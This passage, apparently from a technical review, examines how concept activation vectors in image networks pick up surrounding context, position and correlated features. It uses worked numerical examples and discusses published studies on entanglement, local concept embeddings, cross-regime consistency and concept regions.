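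The limit for bicycles is loose, and a large limit isn't evidence that the capture rates differ. It also applies only to left and right views, which show the same parts. Side and front views of a wheel have much less in common, and the driving study has no images for comparing them.

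## Surroundings, correlated features and position in the frame

An image label records that a photograph contains a wheel, but not where the wheel is. A direction fitted to such labels can therefore match them by detecting roads, which often appear with wheels. Its score may be low for a wheel away from any road and high for an empty road.

### How a road enters a direction for wheels

In the earlier gravel example, gravel was as common with wheels as without them, so a classifier did best by cancelling it out. Roads, however, predict wheels. Suppose activations are averaged over the image, with one channel for wheels and one for roads. A wheel adds 1 to the first channel, and a road adds 4 to the second because roads usually cover more of a photograph. If 90 per cent of the images with wheels and 10 per cent of those without show a road, the pattern CAV is (1, 3.2).

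| Image | Activation | Score along (1, 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel on a road | (1, 4) | 13.8 |
| Wheel, no road | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Road, no wheel | (0, 4) | 12.8 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

With the midpoint threshold of 6.9, the direction classifies an image as containing wheels exactly when the image contains a road. This classification is still correct for 90 per cent of images.

A support vector machine that allows no errors would give (1, 0) for these four points, with no weight on the road. But with noise of standard deviation 1 in each channel, (1, 0) is only 69 per cent accurate, compared with 89 per cent for the pattern CAV, so a method that maximises accuracy will keep some weight on the road. If every wheel in the probe set stands on a road and no other image shows one, both methods give (1, 4), because the labels do not distinguish wheels from roads. Better comparison images solve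 the problem, since the pattern CAV becomes (1, 0) if 90 per cent of the images without wheels also show roads.

Fitting a direction to masks also helps, because the masks label the road beside a wheel as background. This doesn't completely separate the wheel from the road, since the activation at a position on the wheel also depends on the pixels around it.

### Red triangles

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a direction entangled with a second concept if it also separates images with and without that concept. Formally, the direction $v_1$ for the first concept is entangled with the second if

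$$v_1\cdot a^{+}>v_1\cdot a^{-}$$

for every activation $a^{+}$ of an image with the second concept and every activation $a^{-}$ of an image without it. The wheel direction in the table meets this definition for roads. Real photographs rarely separate so cleanly, and Nicolson and colleagues mostly looked for entanglement by measuring the cosine similarity between directions.

The synthetic dataset Elements allows control over which concepts occur together. Each image contains four objects that vary in shape, colour, texture, size, brightness and position, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". A small convolutional network was trained on each of three versions. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The directions for "red"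 and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two directions fitted to the same concept.

But the probe images changed along with the networks' training data. For "red", Nicolson and colleagues filled each probe image with red objects of any shape that occurs in the dataset. In the third version these are all triangles, and the probe images for "triangle" contain the same kinds of object. The two directions would therefore be nearly the same whatever the network had learned. Probing that network with red squares and blue triangles would show whether it represents the two properties separately.

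The second version produced a misleading TCAV score. The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape, and in the first version only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second, "red" also scored high. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network uses red. But perfect accuracy doesn't rule this out, because every red object in this version is a triangle. A network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle could also be right every time. Testing it on red striped squares would reveal this.

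Directions for different colours had negative similarities, so the direction for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned that an object has only one colour. The comparison images could also produce negative similarities. If each of three colours has its own perpendicular channel, subtracting the average of all three from each gives directions with a cosine of −0.5, even though the network represents the colours separately. With six colours the cosine is −0.2, and the negative similarities were indeed weaker in a version of Elements with six colours.

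The results were less tidy for real photographs. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the directions most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedges in the probe set stood beside a path or road.

### Position in the frame

The original CAV has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so it can also depend on where the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues call a direction spatially dependent with respect to two locations if every instance at the first location scores higher than every instance at the second. To see which parts of the frame matter, they compute the length of the weight vector at each grid position,

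$$S_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_k v_{ijk}^2}.$$

When the red objects in the probe images appeared on only one side, the large weights were on that side and the weights elsewhere were near zero. Directions for stripes in ImageNet photographs behaved similarly when the researchers greyed out the middle or the edges of the images.

A probe set with the concept in all parts of the frame doesn't entirely prevent a CAV from weighting some parts more than others. Individual CAVs for stripes still had uneven weights. The pattern changed with the random comparison images, and the weights evened out only when averaged over many CAVs. A single CAV may therefore give arbitrarily more weight to one part of the frame.

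Position-specific directions can also show whether a network responds to a concept differently depending on where the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the direction for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from chance. In a vision transformer, the left and right scores also differed, but much less.

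With one weight per channel, the weights do not depend on position, but the activations still can, because a channel may respond differently near the edge of the image.

### Skin lesions and the choice of negative examples

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to a medical case, modelled on an earlier study of skin cancer diagnosis. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, with an AUC of 0.91 on validation images, and fitted CAVs for clinical concepts such as regular and irregular vascular structures. They also fitted CAVs for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which might mislead the network.

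With random lesion images as negative examples, the CAVs for clinical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the negative examples were images that experts had labelled as lacking the structure. But opposite concepts then often had the most similar directions, which did not happen with random negatives. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other concept.

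Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative examples made the directions for opposite concepts similar, and a simple calculation supports this. If regular, irregular and absent structures each have their own perpendicular channel, subtracting "absent" from the other two gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5. Subtracting the average of all three gives a cosine of −0.5, so the choice of negative examples alone can reverse the sign of the similarity. Both directions in the first pair score either kind of vascular structure above an absent one, so a tester who labels one of them "regular" will misread it.

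The researchers concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. One set was too inaccurate, and the other did not seem to represent the concepts in its labels.

The CAVs for corners, borders and rulers were 80 to 90 per cent accurate. In earlier layers, the largest weights for dark corners were in the corners of the frame, as expected, but those for dark borders were mostly along the top. Randomly flipping the probe images raised accuracy for all three concepts but barely evened out the weights for borders. The TCAV score for rulers was above chance in one layer and below it in a later one, although the CAVs for those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues also reviewed published uses of CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision and found that almost none included checks for these problems.

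### Directions fitted without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how accurate a direction can be if its training images don't contain the concept. For each of their 148 concepts, they fitted an ordinary classifier CAV and ran it on further images without the concept until it had misclassified 50 as containing it. They then trained a second classifier with those 50 images as positive examples. The resulting "false positive" CAVs were 74 per cent accurate on average at detecting the original concepts, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary CAVs.

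The ordinary and false positive CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the accuracy of ordinary CAVs comes from spurious correlations. But the 50 false positives are images that score high along the ordinary CAV, so a CAV fitted to them will tend to point the same way, whatever the ordinary CAV represents. For example, some cows would score high along even an excellent CAV for horses, and a CAV fitted to those cows would resemble the one for horses.

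The mistakes are better evidence that the CAVs respond to context. They suggested that the CAV for "car" responded to roads and buildings, and that the CAV for "building" responded to sky. The mistakes for "dog", however, suggested a response to features of other animals, which look like dogs but are not part of their surroundings.

The researchers also subtracted each ordinary CAV's component along the false positive CAV. To see the effect, they generated synthetic images whose activations matched a direction as closely as possible. For "car", the images generated from the ordinary CAV contained patches of vegetation and road, which were much less prominent after the subtraction.

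### Image labels, masks and new backgrounds

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the effect of context directly by keeping the object and replacing everything behind it with random backgrounds that did not contain the concept. For directions with one weight per channel, average accuracy fell as follows, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Direction | Original images | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
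| Classifier CAV | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Pattern CAV | 82.3% | 53.9% |
| Trained on masks | 72.8% | 60.7% |

When the classifier CAV was set to reject 85 per cent of images without the concept, it found only about 29 per cent of the objects on new backgrounds. The mask-trained direction did worst on the original images but best on the new ones. Averaging the two directions kept the full 84.8 per cent on the original images and reached 58.6 per cent on the new ones.

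More training images made the classifier CAV and the mask-trained direction more accurate, but not the pattern CAV. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that rare counterexamples hardly change a mean. If 99 of 100 images with a car also show a road, the hundredth has little effect on the mean, whereas a classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate it. Pattern CAVs for different concepts were also more alike than classifier CAVs, with average cosines of 0.36 and 0.07. Pahde and colleagues showed that the pattern CAV is robust to distractors unrelated to the concept, but this robustness doesn't extend to surroundings that accompany the concept.

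A third measure, augmentation robustness, compares activations before and after a change to the image. If the change moves the activation by $\Delta a$ and the direction $v$ has length 1, the score is

$$R=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|v\cdot\Delta a_i|}{\lVert\Delta a_i\rVert}.$$

Robustness is 1 if the change leaves the score along $v$ unchanged. For directions with a weight at every position, robustness to replacing the background was 0.91 for pattern CAVs, 0.94 for classifier CAVs and 0.99 for mask-trained directions. A random direction with the same 100,352 weights would score about 0.997, higher than all three. High robustness therefore doesn't show that a direction represents the concept, although a low value can reveal that the direction depends on the background.

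The concept localisation maps that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used for their localisation scores also reveal which surroundings a direction relies on. The value at each of the $HW$ grid positions is

$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{b}{HW}+\sum_k v_{ijk}\,a_{ijk},$$

where $b$ is the classifier's constant term. The values add up to the classifier's score for the image, so the map shows where that score comes from.

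On images of cars, the classifier CAV often highlighted wheels and the road below them, while the mask-trained direction highlighted textures spread over the whole car. On images of buildings, the classifier CAV with a weight at every position strongly highlighted the upper-left corner. The researchers suggest that it was responding to sky, as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. They were surprised that it didn't highlight the rest of the sky, and suspect that the way convolutional networks pad the edges of an image gives the corners a distinctive activation. A CAV with one weight per channel was much less prone to this effect but still showed it.

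The directions appear to contain more than context. With every fitting method, a small step along the direction for "dog" raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, and its scores for most other classes about half the time.

### Context matters most for small objects

Small objects show less detail, so their surroundings should matter more for recognising them. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) measured this in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, using objects from 55 COCO categories. People saw either a whole photograph or only the rectangle around the object, usually for a fifth of a second, then named the object. The researchers gave the same task to CATNet, a network they designed to process the object and the whole image in parallel.

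When people saw only the rectangle, they named 14 per cent of the smallest objects (16 to 32 pixels) and 67 per cent of the largest (224 to 288 pixels). Seeing the full photograph multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects, to roughly 66 per cent, and by 1.1 for the largest, to roughly 74 per cent. Context therefore removed most of the disadvantage of being small. For CATNet, the factors were 2.5 and 1.05. Zhang and colleagues had trained CATNet only on full photographs, so it may have had difficulty with the rectangles partly because they were unlike its training images. YOLO3, a standard object detector, made little use of context for small objects.

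The experiment measured recognition and did not involve concept directions, but size and context can interact in a fitted direction too. In the example with roads, a wheel added 1 to its channel and a road added 4, and the direction detected only roads. If the wheels are large enough to add 4 as well, the same mix of images gives a pattern CAV of (4, 3.2) and a midpoint threshold of 14.4. A wheel without a road then scores 16 and a road without a wheel scores 12.8, so the direction classifies every image correctly.

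When a concept direction for wheels misses a small wheel far from any road, the wheel's size, its surroundings or both could be the cause. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing large and small wheels in the same surroundings.

Zhang and colleagues also pasted objects into other photographs. Both people and CATNet recognised objects less well in an unsuitable scene than with no surroundings. A suitable scene helped people recognise small objects, but less than the original photograph did, perhaps because pasting left visible edges or wrong relative sizes. The images that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues made with new backgrounds could have the same flaws. Pasting objects onto other typical backgrounds would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the pasting itself.

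### Does the context belong to the concept?

One reply to these findings is that context can be part of what the network has learned. If its channels respond to wheels and roads together, a direction that leaves out the road would misrepresent the network.

Some networks rely on context. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that a vision transformer trained on ImageNet uses to recognise a class, but that rarely appear with that class in a broader collection of images. The search found such features for freight cars and hummingbirds. Other networks seem less affected. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tested DINOv2, SigLIP and another vision transformer on Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images link bird type to a water or land background. The models did not seem to pick up the link, and the researchers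 could not explain why.

A tester can investigate where the context in a direction comes from by changing the image, for example by replacing the road behind a wheel, and comparing the activations at positions on the wheel before and after. If they barely change, the network represents the wheel separately, and the road probably entered the direction through the probe set. If they change a lot, the surroundings are part of how the network represents the wheel. A network can also represent two things separately and use both for its output, which is one possible reason for the positive relevance on surfboards in the "person" maps. Two directions would then describe the network better than one mixed direction.

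A direction can describe a network accurately and still have a misleading label. If a direction responds to empty roads, for example, a tester who calls it "wheel" will draw the wrong conclusion about wheels in a workshop.

### Separating correlated concepts after training

Where the network does represent two concepts separately, it may be possible to correct their directions without retraining it. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit many pattern CAVs together and penalise similarity between them. They minimise

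$$L=L_{\text{fit}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2,$$

where each row of $C$ is one direction scaled to length 1. The entries of $CC^{\top}$ are the cosines between all pairs of directions, so the second term is zero only if every pair is perpendicular. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much this matters relative to the original fit.

Tests of the method used VGG16 and ResNet18 with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes. Beards, moustaches and neckties often appear together in these photographs, and their ordinary directions are similar. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the directions were almost perpendicular. In most experiments, average AUC rose at first and then settled slightly lower. The change varied by attribute, with AUC falling most for "young" in VGG16 and rising for "pale skin". A very large $\alpha$ caused a sharp drop in AUC.

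Some of the drop in AUC may occur even if the direction detects its concept just as well. If the test photographs contain the same correlations, responding to beards raises the AUC of a direction for "necktie", so its AUC falls when it stops responding to them. Photographs of neckties on people without beards would give a fairer measure.

A larger concern is that perpendicular directions can still be wrong. In the example with small wheels, a pattern CAV fitted to "road" on the same images is (0.8, 4), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the wheel direction (1, 3.2). Rotating the two apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular turns the wheel direction into (0.86, 0.51). Along this new direction, a road without a wheel still scores 2.0, while a wheel without a road scores only 0.9. The method also takes the original fit into account, so it may not produce exactly this pair, but the penalty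 alone can't identify the right one. The penalty can also push apart the directions of concepts that do share features, such as smiling and high cheekbones. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image concept vectors, separately measures how perpendicular the vectors are and how independently they function.

Erogullari and colleagues also tested whether the adjusted directions were better for removing a shortcut from a network. They added a timestamp to 40 per cent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that VGG16 would learn it as a shortcut. A white box appeared in half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. They then subtracted the activation along the timestamp direction while the network ran. With the ordinary pattern CAV, this helped only slightly on images with timestamps and considerably lowered accuracy on those without. With the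 adjusted direction, the network did well on both, and heat maps for the timestamp no longer highlighted the box. This is good evidence that the adjustment can help, although a timestamp and a box are easier to tell apart than a beard and a moustache.

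## One direction, several directions or a region

When a direction captures some wheels and misses others, a tester can try to refit it or stop using a single direction. Researchers have proposed representing a concept by several directions, by a subspace with several dimensions, or by a bounded region of activation space. Each of these can represent arrangements of activations that one direction cannot, but needs more data or is harder to interpret. Before using one, a tester needs evidence that the network splits or spreads the concept in this way.

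### One vector per image

A direction fitted to many images averages out rare kinds of instance, and smaller random samples don't solve the problem. Suppose 10 of 100 images show a rare kind of wheel, and a researcher fits a vector to 10 images drawn at random. The chance that at least seven of them show the rare kind is less than one in a million. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, by Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, makes this calculation and avoids the averaging by fitting a separate vector, a local concept embedding (LoCE), to each image:

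1. Take one image and the mask of the concept in it, and rescale the mask and the activation map to 100 by 100 positions.
2. Start with a weight of zero on every channel, and adjust the weights for 50 rounds until the weighted sum of the channels reproduces the mask as well as possible.
3. Repeat this for every image.
4. Group similar vectors into clusters.
5. Average the vectors in each cluster, and use the mean as a concept direction for that group.

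The fit is the same as Net2Vec's in most respects, but it balances object and background within each image. If the concept covers a share $f$ of the image, $L_p$ is the true mask at pixel $p$ and $M_p$ the predicted one, the fit maximises

$$\frac1N\sum_p\bigl[(1-f)\,M_pL_p+f\,(1-M_p)(1-L_p)\bigr].$$

This equals $f(1-f)$ times the sum of the average of $M_p$ over the object and the average of $1-M_p$ over the background. A distant car therefore counts as much as everything around it, however few pixels it covers. Several instances in one image aren't balanced against each other, because the mask covers all of them together. In a photograph with a near car and a distant one, the near car still dominates the vector.

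Mikriukov and colleagues mainly cluster the vectors with Ward's method. It starts with every vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. Cutting the resulting tree at some height gives the final clusters. As an alternative, they compress the vectors to two dimensions and fit a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of distributions.

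The researchers tested six networks. MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN are classifiers trained on ImageNet, and YOLOv5 and DETR are detectors trained on COCO. ViT and SWIN are transformers, and DETR combines a convolutional network with a transformer. The main data were 3,212 masks from 2,382 COCO images, covering people, eight kinds of vehicle and ten kinds of animal. They also used Pascal images and 165 photographs of capybaras, which none of the networks had been trained to recognise.

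### Near cars, surfers and cats beside monitors

In both detectors, the clusters for "car" corresponded to near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, the researchers found only near and middle-distance clusters. They suggest that training on ImageNet's photographs, which mostly show one prominent object, does little to make a classifier represent distant cars, and that the grid in a classifier's deeper layers is too coarse to represent them.

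The vectors for people formed groups by distance, pose, activity, clothing and background, including small clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. Searching for the nearest neighbours of a single vector gave similar results. The neighbours of a cat beside a monitor included other cats beside monitors, and those of a person with a surfboard included other surfing scenes. However, the neighbours of a group of baseball players also included skiers, so neighbours did not always share a setting.

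Vectors for different categories often lay close together, and more than 20 per cent of nearest neighbours came from another category. The average retrieval score for the five nearest neighbours, which would be 1 if every neighbour belonged to the right category, ranged from 0.28 in a middle layer of ViT to 0.73 in an early transformer layer of DETR. A random neighbour would belong to the right category about 7 per cent of the time, so even the lowest-scoring layer separated the categories to some extent.

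Some of the mixing came from the labels. COCO's "truck" category includes vans, pickups and articulated lorries. COCO also marks a few vehicles as both a car and a truck, with almost the same mask, which produces two nearly identical vectors in different categories. One such error can bring the study's separation score for cars close to zero, because the score divides the smallest distance between any car vector and any vector from another category by the average distance between car vectors. Cars scored between 0.05 and 0.14, and zebras between 0.36 and 0.78.

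### Do the clusters show sub-concepts?

Mikriukov and colleagues infer that networks split "car" into sub-concepts, and that one global vector is often too simple to represent a concept. Schwalbe, one of those colleagues, had earlier concluded that networks represent body parts mostly the same way at every size. The clusters are weaker evidence against that conclusion than they appear.

Each vector separates an object from its own background, so two vectors can differ even if the network represents both objects identically. Suppose a layer has one channel each for wheels, roads and grass, so that every wheel produces the activation (2, 0, 0), road produces (0, 2, 0) and grass produces (0, 0, 2). If we simplify the fit to subtracting the background from the object, a wheel on a road gives (2, −2, 0) and a wheel on grass gives (2, 0, −2). These vectors are 60 degrees apart, and many of each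 would form two distinct clusters. Yet the single direction (1, 0, 0) separates every wheel from both backgrounds, since wheels score 2 on it and the backgrounds score 0.

The clusters of skiers, surfers and tennis players could arise in the same way from snow, water and courts. The distance groups could too, since a near car may hide most of the road while a distant one is surrounded by it. The researchers consider this sensitivity to context useful because it lets them search for objects in particular settings. They suggest removing the sensitivity by pasting each object onto many random backgrounds, but leave this to future work.

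The three groups of cars also depend on the height at which the researchers cut the tree, which they chose by hand. Ward's method divides any set of vectors into as many groups as the user wants, whether or not there are gaps between the groups. If cars were spread evenly along a line from near to distant, dividing the line into three equal parts would account for 89 per cent of the variation. The groups would look convincing, but a car just inside one group would be more similar to its neighbour across the boundary than to most of its own group.

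Choosing the number of clusters by a statistical criterion doesn't fully solve this. Describing a single curved cloud of vectors takes several bell-shaped clusters, and, as the researchers acknowledge, compressing the vectors to two dimensions can distort their spacing. A gap between the groups that persists when the backgrounds are matched would be better evidence for sub-concepts.

A practical test is whether several directions find the concept better than one. The table shows the average IoU over all COCO categories in the layers used in the study's search for sub-concepts.

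| Network | Vector fitted to the same image | Best-matching cluster mean | One Net2Vec vector | Mean of all local vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| DETR | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| EfficientNet | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| ViT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| SWIN | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

Across the 17 layers compared, the cluster means did better than Net2Vec in 13 and worse in 4, with an average gain of 0.03. Mikriukov and colleagues describe them as consistently comparable to Net2Vec or slightly better, which is fair for the convolutional networks but not for ViT and SWIN, where the cluster means did clearly worse.

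The two detectors, in which the researchers found distant cars, showed larger gains than the classifiers. For vehicles alone, the gain was 0.10 in YOLOv5 and 0.08 in DETR. These gains are the study's best evidence that several directions can help. But if "best-matching" means the researchers picked the cluster mean whose mask fitted each image best, they used the true mask to choose, and a tester doesn't have that mask for a new image. The researchers also appear to have clustered all the categories together, which gave only about 17 to 21 clusters in total, so the comparison doesn't test the three groups of cars directly.

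The mean of all the local vectors did worse than Net2Vec in every layer, even though both use one direction for the whole concept. Averaging vectors that each suit one image is evidently a poor way to fit a shared direction. For a fairer comparison, the researchers could train a Net2Vec vector on each cluster and test it on new images from every cluster.

Some of the variation between vectors may also come from how they were fitted. For animals in the last EfficientNet layer, the local vectors averaged an IoU of 0.58, compared with 0.64 for Net2Vec's shared vectors, although a vector fitted to one image should match that image's mask at least as well as a shared one does. The fit doesn't maximise IoU, and it can stop before reaching the best solution. At the network's usual input size, that layer also has only 49 positions for 320 channels, so very different vectors can fit the same mask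 equally well.

The vectors aren't arbitrary, though. When the researchers added noise of 1 per cent of the maximum brightness to the images, the correlation between old and new vectors was at least 0.95 in every layer except those in SWIN. With 10 per cent noise, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.85.

Very small objects cause another problem, because rescaling can erase their masks. In one EfficientNet layer, the fit failed completely for 14.5 per cent of images at a resolution of 50 by 50, 4.5 per cent at 100 by 100 and 0.4 per cent at 200 by 200. Some distant cars may therefore be missing from the clusters because of the method, not the network.

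### Three dots, three fingers and a handwritten 3

Comparing images of the same kind avoids much of the background problem. Subtracting the average activation for images of clean kitchens from that for dirty kitchens cancels out the features common to all kitchens. A researcher can then do the same for carpets and check whether the two differences point in the same direction.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, made such comparisons in 46 image encoders. They included convolutional networks and transformers, some trained with class labels, some with captions and some on images alone. The ten concepts were changes from one value to another, each in two or more kinds of image, which the study calls regimes:

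- the number two to the number three, in dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres
- young to old, in faces and hands
- dog to horse, in photographs, sketches and other styles
- seven changes of state, such as clean to dirty in carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms

Within a regime, Sonthalia and colleagues take equal numbers of images with each value and pair them so that the total distance between partners in activation space is as small as possible. The aim is to compare images that differ in little except the concept. For each pair $k$, let $\Delta_k$ be the second activation minus the first. They measure how well it agrees with the average difference over the other pairs, $\hat v_{-k}$, and call the result direction consistency:

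$$DC(S)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\bigl(\Delta_k,\hat v_{-k}\bigr).$$

To get a score between two regimes, they fit the direction in one and compare it with the differences in the other. They then test whether the score is higher than the score for random pairs of images, using a stricter threshold when there are more regimes. A concept has local linearity if the scores within regimes pass, and global linearity if the scores between regimes pass too. If the scores pass within regimes but not between them, they call the result fragmented linearity. The fragmentation score is the share of regime pairs that fail.

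Within regimes, 99.1 per cent of 2,530 tests passed. Between regimes, 52.2 per cent of 13,984 did.

| Change | Share of tests between regimes that passed |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that directions carry over when the visible signs of the concept stay the same. For example, wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands, and a horse keeps its shape in a sketch. The visible signs of the number three, however, differ between a handwritten 3 and three fingers.

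The near-perfect result within regimes is less impressive than it sounds, because an encoder can pass even when its activations for the two values overlap heavily. Pairing the images doesn't change the average difference, which is the mean activation for one value minus the mean for the other, as in a pattern CAV. The score is positive on average whenever these means differ. The overall figure of 52.2 per cent depends mostly on the seven changes of state, which supply 278 of the 304 regime pairs tested in each encoder. Averaging the ten concepts equally gives 67 per cent. Changes of state also had only 30 images per value in each regime, compared with 100 for counting, so weak agreement was harder to detect.

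Directions can pass the test without being close together. If differences between pairs are about equally long, the score between two regimes is roughly the score within the second regime times the cosine of the angle between their directions. Dividing the between-regime score by the within-regime score gives the approximate cosine, and from that the angle. For the change from two to three, the published scores give the following results.

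| Encoder | Average score within regimes | Regime pairs that passed | Angle between directions in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 0.50 | 4 of 12 | 84–87° |
| DINOv3 | 0.54 | 6 of 12 | 76–81° |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.58 | 2 of 12 | about 59° |
| CLIP | 0.66 | 12 of 12 | 66–81° |
| SigLIP | 0.74 | 12 of 12 | 45–75° |

CLIP has a fragmentation score of zero, yet its directions for different regimes are at least 66 degrees apart. A direction fitted to dots would miss most of the signal on fingers. The closest pair of directions is SigLIP's for dots and spheres, which look much more alike than digits and fingers do.

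### Have newer encoders moved towards one direction?

According to the study, modern encoders have increasingly consistent directions across regimes. Its main evidence is that encoders that scored higher within regimes also tended to score higher between them. The rank correlation was positive for all ten concepts, ranging from 0.38 (ripe to unripe) to 0.89 (dog to horse).

Part of this correlation follows from how the scores are built. The score between regimes is roughly the score within a regime multiplied by a cosine, so the two scores would rise together even if that cosine were the same positive number in every encoder. Showing that directions have converged requires comparing the angles. For counting, the angles do support convergence, since SigLIP's are mostly smaller than CLIP's and both encoders share directions across pairs for which the supervised transformer shows no detectable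 agreement.

The encoders' results don't closely follow their release dates, though the study doesn't make this comparison. For DINOv3, released in 2025, half of the regime pairs passed for counting and 5 of 12 for cleanliness. For CLIP, released in 2021, 12 passed for counting and 11 for cleanliness. Training on captions might explain this difference better than age does, because the word "three" can accompany pictures of fingers, dots and digits. Sonthalia and colleagues note that language, unlike images, makes this connection explicit, but they didn't test whether captions cause the difference.

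They did test whether a direction from one regime could classify images from another. Encoders with more consistent directions did better, with rank correlations of 0.77 for counting, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for fog and sun. But they used five labelled images per value from the new regime to place the threshold. This matters for capture because the same direction may need a different threshold in each regime. For example, if images of two and three dots score 0 and 1 but images of two and three fingers score 5 and 6, no single threshold separates two from three in both regimes.

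The dog-to-horse concept is the most relevant to wheels, and it was almost never fragmented. But the study's regimes were picture styles, not sizes, angles or surroundings, and it used only each encoder's final output for the whole image. The results make it more plausible that current encoders have one direction for an object, though they don't show that this direction captures small or turned instances.

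### Which arrangements each structure can represent

If a network arranges a concept so that one direction fails, the best replacement depends on where the background lies. The table compares three arrangements, two of which match earlier examples: the background midway between large and small wheels, and an object whose activation moves in a circle as the object turns.

| Structure | Background midway between two kinds of instance | Instances midway between two kinds of background | Instances in a circle around the background |
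|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | No | No | No |
| Several directions, any of which may respond | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subspace | Usually | No | Usually |
| Convex region | No | Yes | No |
| Region of any shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A convex region contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points, so one that includes both large and small wheels must also include the background midway between them. A convex region helps in the opposite case, when the concept lies between two things that aren't the concept, because a direction can exclude only one of them.

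The score for a subspace is the length of the activation's component within it, ignoring the sign. In the wheel example, the line along (1, −3) gives 3 for large wheels, −3 for small wheels and 0 for the background, so the lengths separate wheels of both sizes from the background. The word "usually" appears in the table because this separation depends on where the zero point of the activation space lies.

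A region of any shape can represent all three arrangements, so it is the safest choice, but only if there are enough examples to draw its boundary. Apparently no study has measured which arrangement networks use for an object at different sizes or angles.

### Regions with curved boundaries

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, replace the CAV's flat boundary with a curved one. They still train a support vector machine on examples with and without the concept, but it compares activations by their distance from the examples. A common version gives the activation $a$ the score

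$$s(a)=b+\sum_i\beta_i\,t_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert a-a_i\rVert^2},$$

where $a_i$ are the training activations, $t_i$ is +1 or −1 as before, and the fit chooses the weights $\beta_i\ge0$ and the constant $b$. Each example raises or lowers the score in its own neighbourhood, and $\gamma$ determines how far its influence reaches. The region consists of all activations with a positive score. It can have several separate parts, so large wheels, small wheels and wheels seen from the front could each occupy their own.

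Crabbé and van der Schaar report that regions describe how concepts are distributed in activation space better than CAVs do, that the resulting explanations of whole classes agree better with human annotations, and that these explanations withstand changes of background. Rotating the activation space doesn't affect the region, because all distances stay the same, but stretching one channel affects it just as it affects a CAV.

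The method's flexibility makes its examples more important. When an activation is far from every example, the exponential terms approach zero and the score returns to $b$. A direction fitted to medium and large wheels may still give a high score to a larger one, but a region does not extrapolate to wheels unlike those in the probe set. A tester who wants the region to cover small wheels seen from the front has to include some in the probe set.

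Regions are also harder to use in explanations. A TCAV score requires a step towards the concept, and global-to-local concept attribution projects relevance onto a vector. With a region, the direction in which the concept score rises fastest changes from one activation to the next, so there is no single vector to inspect or compare. A curved boundary is more likely than a flat one to recover information that the network never uses.

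Mikriukov and colleagues object that treating a concept as a region still assumes a clear boundary, whereas representations of cars and trucks overlap. Their evidence for this overlap comes from vectors fitted to images, not from the activations themselves. A car vector and a truck vector can be similar, and each can separate its vehicle from the street, even if the activations for cars and trucks don't overlap.

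### Subspaces with several dimensions

A subspace lets a concept vary along several directions while keeping the mathematics linear. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) finds such subspaces without concept labels. The method collects the activation vectors at individual grid positions and expresses each as a combination of as few others as possible. Vectors that help to reconstruct each other probably lie in the same subspace, so the method puts them in one cluster. Principal component analysis then finds the main axes of each cluster, and a rule of thumb determines how many to keep.

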